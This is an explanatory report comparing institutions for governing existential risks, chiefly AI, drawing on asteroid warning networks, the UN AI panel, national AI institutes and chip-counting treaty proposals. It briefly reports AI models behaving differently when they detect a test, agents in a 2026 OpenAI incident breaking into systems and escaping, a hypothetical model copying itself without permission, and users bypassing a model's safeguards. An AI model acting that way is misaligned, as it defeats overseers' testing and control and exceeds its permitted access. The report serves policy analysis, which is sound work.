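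AI is the exception, though not because of the plan. In 2023 the government set up what became its AI Security Institute with an initial £100 million, nearly 400 times the yearly cost of Ord's AI unit. Ministers found the money within months after ChatGPT made the subject urgent and visible, but a general office for extreme risks never attracted comparable funding.

### An asteroid with a 3 percent chance of impact

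The most successful long-term institution is the system that watches for asteroids. In 2013 the UN General Assembly endorsed the creation of two groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network links the observatories and institutes that find asteroids and calculate their paths. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies that might have to deflect one. Neither group can give orders, and the members pay for their own work.

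The groups agreed in advance on what would make them act:

| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network issues a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Countries at risk begin preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Space agencies begin planning a mission | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4. It was probably 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By 27 January 2025 the estimated chance of impact had passed 1 percent. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first formal warning of a possible impact.

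The estimate then rose, and on 18 February NASA put it at 3.1 percent, the highest ever recorded for an object of that size. Such estimates normally behave this way, though the rise alarmed many people. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1,000,000 kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and that the Earth covers 12,700 kilometres of it. The chance of impact is about 1.3 percent. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 percent. One more observation may leave the Earth off the line, and the chance then drops to almost nothing.

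That is what happened with the asteroid 2024 YR4. Observatories around the world gave it priority, and by 24 February NASA put the chance of impact at 0.004 percent. The space agencies had discussed the asteroid in Vienna early that month and decided that it was too soon to design a mission. With almost eight years left before the possible impact, they had time to wait for more observations. The James Webb Space Telescope later narrowed the estimate of the asteroid's size to about 60 metres.

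The institutions did this well. They warned the public while the danger was still uncertain, published each new estimate as the estimates rose, and withdrew the warning within four weeks. They did not have to negotiate a procedure, and nobody seems to have suppressed the numbers to avoid a panic.

The test was still easy in one respect, because no government had to pay for a deflection or accept a risk on another's behalf. A partly successful mission could move the point of impact from one country to another, and the space agencies have no agreed way to decide whether to accept that risk. The advisory group could only have made recommendations, even if the estimate had risen to 100 percent.

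### What asteroid watchers have that AI watchers lack

The asteroid groups had an estimate of the chance of impact that everyone accepted. NASA, the European Space Agency and an Italian team each calculate it independently, using public observations, so a government that distrusts one can check another. Nobody has an equivalent estimate for the chance of losing control over AI, and the UN's scientific panel declined to give one.

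The thresholds mattered almost as much as the estimate. When the estimate passed 1 percent, the network did not have to debate whether that was high enough to worry about. Governments could agree on thresholds for AI without a probability by tying them to events that testers can observe. For example, if a model copied itself to outside computers without permission, its developer might have to inform other governments within a day. AI companies have written their own thresholds, but they can also revise them.

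The third condition is the hardest to reproduce for AI. Everyone who learned of the asteroid 2024 YR4 wanted the same outcome, because no company stood to profit from it and no country stood to gain an advantage over its rivals. Anyone with a good enough telescope could also look for it. AI developers profit from releasing their models and control most of the evidence about them, so a network of AI observers would need a legal right to that evidence before it could do what the asteroid network does with public data.

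An asteroid's orbit also stays the same whatever astronomers publish, whereas developers change their models every few months and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Astronomers had a long time to prepare, too. Congress told NASA in 1998 to find 90 percent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and NASA took until about 2011 to do so. That is a good record for a programme that outlasted three presidents, but it is slow by the standards of AI.

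### Which designs last, and which have influence

The two surviving national offices and the asteroid groups are alike in that others must respond to them at set times or on set occasions. Finland's government writes a report on the future in each parliamentary term, and the committee answers it. Welsh public bodies must reply to recommendations, and a 1 percent chance of an asteroid impact triggers a warning. Officials can't neglect such an office without visibly skipping a step. By contrast, Congress could pass any bill without consulting the American technology office.

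A legal foundation helps an office survive, though less than advocates hope. It kept the Israeli commission in existence for four more years, but with nobody in charge. The bigger danger in most of these cases was that politicians left a post empty or a budget line at zero, which they could do without repealing a law. A guaranteed budget for several years would protect an office better than a founding law alone. So would having members who cover their own costs, as the observatories do, provided that the work is already part of their job.

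Influence and survival do not always go together. Finland's committee has lasted more than thirty years, but even its admirers struggle to name a decision it reversed. Hungary's ombudsman had a visible effect in less than four years. Longevity matters most for dangers that last for centuries. If Hassabis and Legg are right, an AI office that had real influence for five years before losing a political fight might have done most of its work by then, provided it did not take three of those years to get started.

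These six cases show very little about whether giving an office power endangers it. Israel's and Hungary's offices, the two national offices that could delay or obstruct decisions, are both among the four that lost their independence or closed. But if four of the six had failed at random, there would still have been a 40 percent chance (4/6 × 3/5) that both of these would be among them.

The sample is also far from random. Researchers write about offices that did something notable or met a dramatic end, so offices that quietly failed or quietly succeeded are likely to be missing. All six come from rich or fairly rich democracies, and none had to restrain a company that its own government regarded as a strategic asset. The table also omits proposals that never became offices, such as Malta's 1992 proposal for a guardian. If it included them, the most common outcome would be that the office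 was never created.

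## Should AI share an office with other existential risks or have its own body?

In 2021 Jerome Glenn called for one UN office to study every threat to humanity's survival, and he has since proposed institutions for artificial general intelligence alone. A shared office could compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, whereas a specialised body would be better at examining AI systems. Governments have mostly chosen specialised bodies so far. The UN's own AI bodies can publish reports and hold meetings, but they cannot inspect an AI company or stop it from training a model.

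### The case for a shared office

AI could cause a catastrophe of its own and also contribute to others. In its July 2026 report, the UN scientific panel warned that people could exploit AI for cyberattacks and biological threats, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. Glenn (2026) expects that AGI could help states and malicious groups build chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, the former Irish president says that ungoverned AI could worsen nuclear risks.

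The links between AI and other risks matter because the cheapest protection may have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a group wants to make a dangerous virus and needs both instructions from an AI model and synthetic DNA from a supplier. If the model's safeguards fail 20 percent of the time and the supplier's checks fail 50 percent of the time, the group gets both in 10 percent of attempts. Halving either failure rate cuts this to 5 percent. An AI body would naturally work on the model's safeguards, even if better checks on DNA orders cost a tenth as much. A shared office could compare the two and pay for the cheaper one.

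The same problem arises with whole budgets. Shulman and Thornley's programme would spend about $300 billion on pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI. Specialists in either field could say what they would do with more money, but someone who understood both would have to judge whether the split was right.

A shared office would also provide a place for work on neglected threats. Two volcanologists studying eruptions large enough to ruin harvests worldwide would not justify a separate agency with its own head, lawyers and accountants, but they could join an office that already had such staff.

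Robinson accepts that AI worsens other dangers but still wants an international body for AI safety. A separate body is reasonable if AI is what increases the other risks. If most catastrophes require several causes, of which AI is only one, a shared office looks better.

The main danger of a shared office is that AI would crowd out the other risks. AI dominated the opening of the General Assembly in September 2026, so most of the funding and questions an office founded now received would probably be about AI. Work on other risks, such as volcanic eruptions, could then be neglected, just as advocates fear AI would be inside a human-security body. If the office never moved money from one threat to another after comparing them, it would be an AI body with a few staff assigned to other risks, and the case for sharing would have failed.

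### The case for a separate AI body

Glenn thinks AI will be much harder to manage than nuclear energy because "Uranium cannot re-write its own atomic code". Physicists understand how a nuclear reaction works, but AI developers cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does. Testers have to run a model many times, alter it and sometimes examine its internal workings to find out whether it has hidden abilities. Few people can do this well, and AI companies pay them far more than the UN does.

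Testers also need access to private laboratories. An unreleased model is a valuable trade secret, and a thief who stole its weights could remove its safeguards. Companies have nevertheless let some specialised government bodies test their models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Those companies would probably be more reluctant to share a model with an international office whose staff mostly worked on other threats.

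Verification, or checking that governments and companies keep their promises, is also a reason to prefer specialists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants, and no international inspectorate covers several unrelated technologies. The chemical inspectorate is a useful precedent for AI because many of the plants it inspects belong to private companies, whose secrets the inspectors have to protect.

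A separate body could also publish faster. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six to seven years to complete each assessment, while the UN's AI panel reports every year and can issue briefs in between. Faster publication means less review, especially of the briefs.

These advantages disappear if companies or governments refuse access, because an expert without access to a model knows little more than a well-informed outsider. The agents in OpenAI's 2026 incident broke into computer systems themselves, which AI and security specialists are well placed to investigate. The case for a separate AI body could weaken if later disasters mostly involved biology laboratories or military commands that had used AI badly, because the body would often be monitoring the wrong organizations.

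Rival governments could also each build their own AI body, and two bodies that each left out the other side's companies could do less than one general office that both sides joined. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers noted that the organization had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments.

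### What the UN's AI panel may do

The UN has its own specialised body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, gives it 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They review existing research and write one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it can inform governments' decisions but may not tell them what to do.

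The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the panel as an "early-warning system" but says it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The resolution also gives it no right to demand a company's records. The panel's September brief on the OpenAI incident showed that it can issue a warning between annual reports.

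No government has to reply to the panel. Welsh public bodies must at least answer their future generations commissioner in writing, and the General Assembly could ask the governments of countries with large AI companies to answer the panel in writing too. That would cost little, but those governments could vote against the request or ignore it.

The panel's remit also excludes military AI. It can report that a chatbot makes biological weapons easier to build, but it cannot study what might happen if a government used an AI system for advice on launching nuclear weapons. This gap is one of the better arguments for a shared office, though the states that kept military AI out of the panel's remit would probably keep it out of the office's too.

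Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says the resolution is vague because governments could not agree on detailed principles. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's members therefore have to write their own rules of procedure. This frees them from the line-by-line approval that governments give to the climate panel's summaries, but they must also decide how to handle their own conflicts of interest.

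### Who pays for the panel?

The General Assembly gave the panel no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute, provided the contributions were made public. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues noted in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The panel did not say in its report how much each had given or on what conditions.

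The critics also found no published declarations of members' interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and to keep doing so after their appointment, but it doesn't require the disclosures to be public. Among other bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

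The dispute intensified in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in the British news site Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation, headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, appeared four days after the panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident.

A tie to a donor does not show that anyone changed a finding, and the brief was unflattering to OpenAI. Influence could also affect which subjects the panel chooses. Tucker and colleagues had already asked why the July report gave so much space to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and less to the harms of systems already in use. They did not doubt the members' integrity, but without a published method for choosing subjects, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from who sits on the panel.

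Banning everyone with ties to industry would exclude people who know things about unreleased systems that most academics do not. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The Oxford *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested that the main committee have no direct ties to industry or government, but that each working group could include up to three experts from industry. Combined with published declarations, this arrangement would probably protect the panel's reputation without losing much knowledge.

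### The Global Dialogue and the UN's digital office

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments discuss the panel's report. The first full session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. If every delegation had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken more than 13 hours. Governments can find out where they agree at a meeting of that size, but they could hardly negotiate a treaty there.

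Before the session, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computers, data and skilled people. Most other groups put safety first. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and child protection, and international cooperation. None is about losing control of AI, although the agenda included a session on safe and trustworthy systems.

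The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This time the co-chairs must also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the UN's digital agreements, where the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The panel members' terms end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, but governments could close or change the panel well before then.

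The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, led by Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Gill, coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies. The office handles logistics and other support, and the UN says it does not direct the scientific work or approve the findings. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to let this office run the secretariat alone, partly because UN agencies compete for AI work as donations shrink. Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation between the office and the panel because the office has its own policy aims.

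A new UN office for existential risk could face the same competition. It would have to work with the digital office, the telecommunications agency and others that already see AI as their responsibility, and some of them might lobby governments to keep it small.

### National institutes and the American task force

National bodies come closest to having inside access to AI companies. Britain founded the first, its AI Security Institute, and the United States followed with the body that became CAISI. Their staff test advanced models, sometimes before release, for abilities such as helping to make weapons or breaking into computer networks. In 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of such institutes, without China.

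The British and American institutes depend on companies' cooperation, and an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 did not change this. Tanner and colleagues explain that developers may choose to give the US government up to 30 days of access before releasing a model, and that the order rules out compulsory licences. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency in charge, and does not mention testing. CAISI's parent agency is only consulted, so the government's best testers may not be the people who receive early access.

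The US government can stop a model, as it showed that same month. According to Rudaw, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its models, and the company disabled them worldwide. The order followed a report, which Anthropic disputed, that users could bypass the safeguards on one model, Fable 5, to find software flaws. Anthropic added safeguards, and the department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

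This is the clearest example of a government acting quickly against a possible danger from AI. No committee had to approve a funding application, and no other country had to consent. But the department used an export law that was not written for AI, and Tucker and colleagues criticise the order as a matter of executive discretion. People in other countries had no say in losing access, and they would have had none if the department had decided to leave a dangerous model running. The order also concerned people misusing a model, whereas an escaped model could keep running on computers that its developer did not control.

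In October the administration added a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups it will consult, from AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to religious organisations. Its leaders come from agencies that can collect secret intelligence and take companies to court, which gives it more potential influence than a purely advisory group. However, it is an American body and answers to a president who opposes international control.

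### Four models from 2023

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues set out four main models for international AI institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), before most of the present bodies existed. Governments have since adopted some of the four models and avoided others.

| Model in 2023 | Its main job | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on AI's opportunities and risks | The UN's scientific panel |
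| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set international standards, help countries meet them and perhaps check compliance | None worldwide |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI as an international partnership and share access to it | None at the scale they proposed |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models | National institutes, on a smaller scale and separately |

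Governments created the commission first because it required the least of them. The governance organisation would have required them to accept common standards, and the collaborative to share a technology they hoped to profit from. Similarly, the less demanding risk report proposed in *Our Common Agenda* survived, while the Emergency Platform did not.

### The report on artificial general intelligence

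Glenn's argument for AI institutions starts with rivalry between countries. The Millennium Project's *Zero-Sum Power Politics vs. Synergetic Politics* (2023) summarises an article in which he treats zero-sum politics, where each country sees another's gain as its own loss, as a threat to human security. It describes the development of AGI before countries agree how to manage it as the most immediate and least understood of the existential threats.

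Companies can fall into the same trap even when they mean well. In Glenn's example, Company A believes it is more responsible than Company B and so feels a duty to reach AGI first. If B, C and D think the same about themselves, each company has a moral reason to hurry, and all may cut corners on safety. A rule that applied to every company might end such a race where better intentions would not.

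In 2025 a panel that Glenn chaired took this argument to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former presidents of the Assembly. The council can lend a proposal some prestige, but it cannot adopt one. The panel's report recommended a special session of the Assembly on AGI, which would consider four measures:

- **An observatory** to follow progress towards AGI and give UN member states early warnings, drawing on the scientific panel's expertise.
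- **A certification system** for secure and trustworthy AGI, which would check that a system is under control, does not deceive people and acts in line with human values.
- **A framework convention**, a treaty with shared aims and flexible additions, to define levels of risk, licensing rules and red lines that nobody may cross.
- **A feasibility study** for a UN agency on AGI, perhaps similar to the IAEA.

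The observatory would be the easiest to create. It would overlap with the scientific panel, which reviews published research, but it could track new models and incidents from week to week. Governments could get much of the benefit by giving the panel a few full-time analysts.

Certifying AI systems as safe is less promising for now because nobody knows how to test whether they are. The scientific panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A certificate might therefore reassure governments without making a system safer. Certifying a company's computer security or incident reporting would be more realistic because auditors can check both.

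A UN agency could take too long to set up. Glenn says that national licensing and a UN agency must be in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet. The IAEA, which had American support, began work in July 1957, about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. At the same pace, an agency proposed today would open in mid-2030, after the dates that Hassabis and Legg forecast for AGI. A convention could start with a few rules for national regulators to apply while governments build the agency.

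### A treaty that counts chips

The most detailed treaty designs begin with the chips used to train AI, because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres more easily than they can track researchers' ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a threshold well below what developers probably used for the leading models of 2023. They would also have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

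The limit on chips could be so low because a few hidden chips would take too long to train a forbidden model. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 percent of that capacity. At that rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, while 16,000 would need less than two days. An owner who hid thousands of chips to train faster would need a large building and a great deal of electricity.

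The limit would weaken as training methods improved. If developers became three times as efficient every year, a run at the legal limit would achieve nine times as much after two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research, but that ban would be much harder to verify. They acknowledge that progress could undermine their plan and that governments lack the political will to adopt it. The treaty would also stop developers from training more advanced models, so it would suit only governments that thought the danger was great enough to justify giving up the benefits of those models.

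Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a milder treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers could train models above a computing threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. The plan builds on institutes that already have testers, but the treaty's members would first have to give those institutes legal powers over companies.

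Either treaty would need US agreement. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. A treaty joined by every country except these two would cover about a tenth of that computing power.

### Washington's opposition and calls for firmer action

The American government has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would accept no attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide. In September 2026, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

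The United States opposed even the scientific panel, which can only publish reports. Its representative, Lovelace, told the UN that Washington would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Inquirer, and complained that the selection of members was not transparent. The first objection has little force against the panel, but it is serious for an agency with inspectors, since authoritarian governments would have a say in how it was run. The second overlaps with what Tucker and colleagues wrote from a very different position, and the panel could answer both critics by publishing more about its members and methods.

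Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity" (Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026)). Türk's office, like the human-security bodies, exists to protect people, so his speech shows that such an institution can take up extinction risk without a dedicated unit. He has also called on the countries that host AI developers or belong to their supply chains to agree on what AI must never do (The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026)). A few of the supply-chain countries make the chips and the chipmaking machines, which gives them influence that most UN members lack.

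Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders that month, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against a race to superintelligence. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that governments should manage AI as they have managed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate, so he knows how inspections of private industry work in practice.

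The next secretary-general will decide how hard the UN pushes on AI. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of secretary-general critical for the UN's work on AI. One candidate has called for regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). A secretary-general can propose a treaty and bring governments together, but cannot make the United States sign it.

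A narrower agreement may be possible. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common model-testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Companies have an interest in shaping the rules they will have to follow, but their request makes it harder for governments to argue that the industry could not cope with any rules.

Aguirre wants each country, on its own, to license AI companies and exclude unsafe ones from its market. The European Union's AI Act already does part of this. It allows the EU's AI Office to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and, if necessary, require the company to restrict or withdraw it in Europe. American companies want European customers, so the EU has some power over them without a treaty. The EU's power is weakest before a model goes on sale, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped.

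### Which powers exist today

The table compares the four possible arrangements by what they could do about a dangerous AI system.

| Function | Human-security bodies as they are | Dedicated unit inside them | Separate office | AI-specific body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Absent: the Trust Fund describes no programme that examines AI models | Proposed: Nurse's emergency platform would look for critical thresholds | Proposed: the Millennium Project's 2021 memo would have it identify threats | Exists nationally: Tanner and colleagues describe CAISI's testing agreements |
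| Assess | Absent for loss of control: the Trust Fund's 2016 guidelines exclude stand-alone research | Proposed: Nurse suggests a yearly review of how crises interact | Proposed: the 2021 memo would have it study how threats develop | Exists: UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 gives the panel this task |
| Warn | Exists for local crises, such as the Trust Fund's flood warnings in Nepal; absent for AI models | Proposed: Nurse's platform would give early warning | Proposed in part: the 2021 memo includes monitoring but no formal alerts | Exists: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a brief in September 2026 |
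| Set rules | Absent: the 2012 human-security resolution creates no new legal duties | Absent: Nurse's strategy sets targets but has no means of enforcing them | Proposed: Ord wants the equivalent of fire-safety codes | Exists in the EU under the AI Act; proposed worldwide by Glenn |
| Verify | Absent: the 2012 resolution requires respect for sovereignty | Absent: Nurse proposes no inspections | Absent: Ord does not say what inspectors could see | Exists in the EU under the AI Act; proposed worldwide by Scher and colleagues |
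| Respond | Absent for AI models: the 2012 resolution rules out coercion | Absent: the 2012 resolution would bind the unit too | Proposed: Ord wants the equivalent of a fire brigade | Exists in the EU under the AI Act; proposed worldwide by Scholefield and colleagues |

AI-specific bodies are the only type that already performs all six functions somewhere, but no single body performs them all worldwide. The strongest action so far came from the US Commerce Department, a trade ministry that fits none of the four columns. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous model next month would use its own ministries, police and courts.

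A dedicated unit or a separate office would add least in the last three rows, where power matters most. Either could do more good by comparing AI with other threats, a task that none of the existing AI bodies has. Governments might need only a few forecasters and economists for this, with a right to ask the specialised bodies for information. The team would not need access to unreleased models, and it could advise a government to spend less on AI if the evidence supported that.
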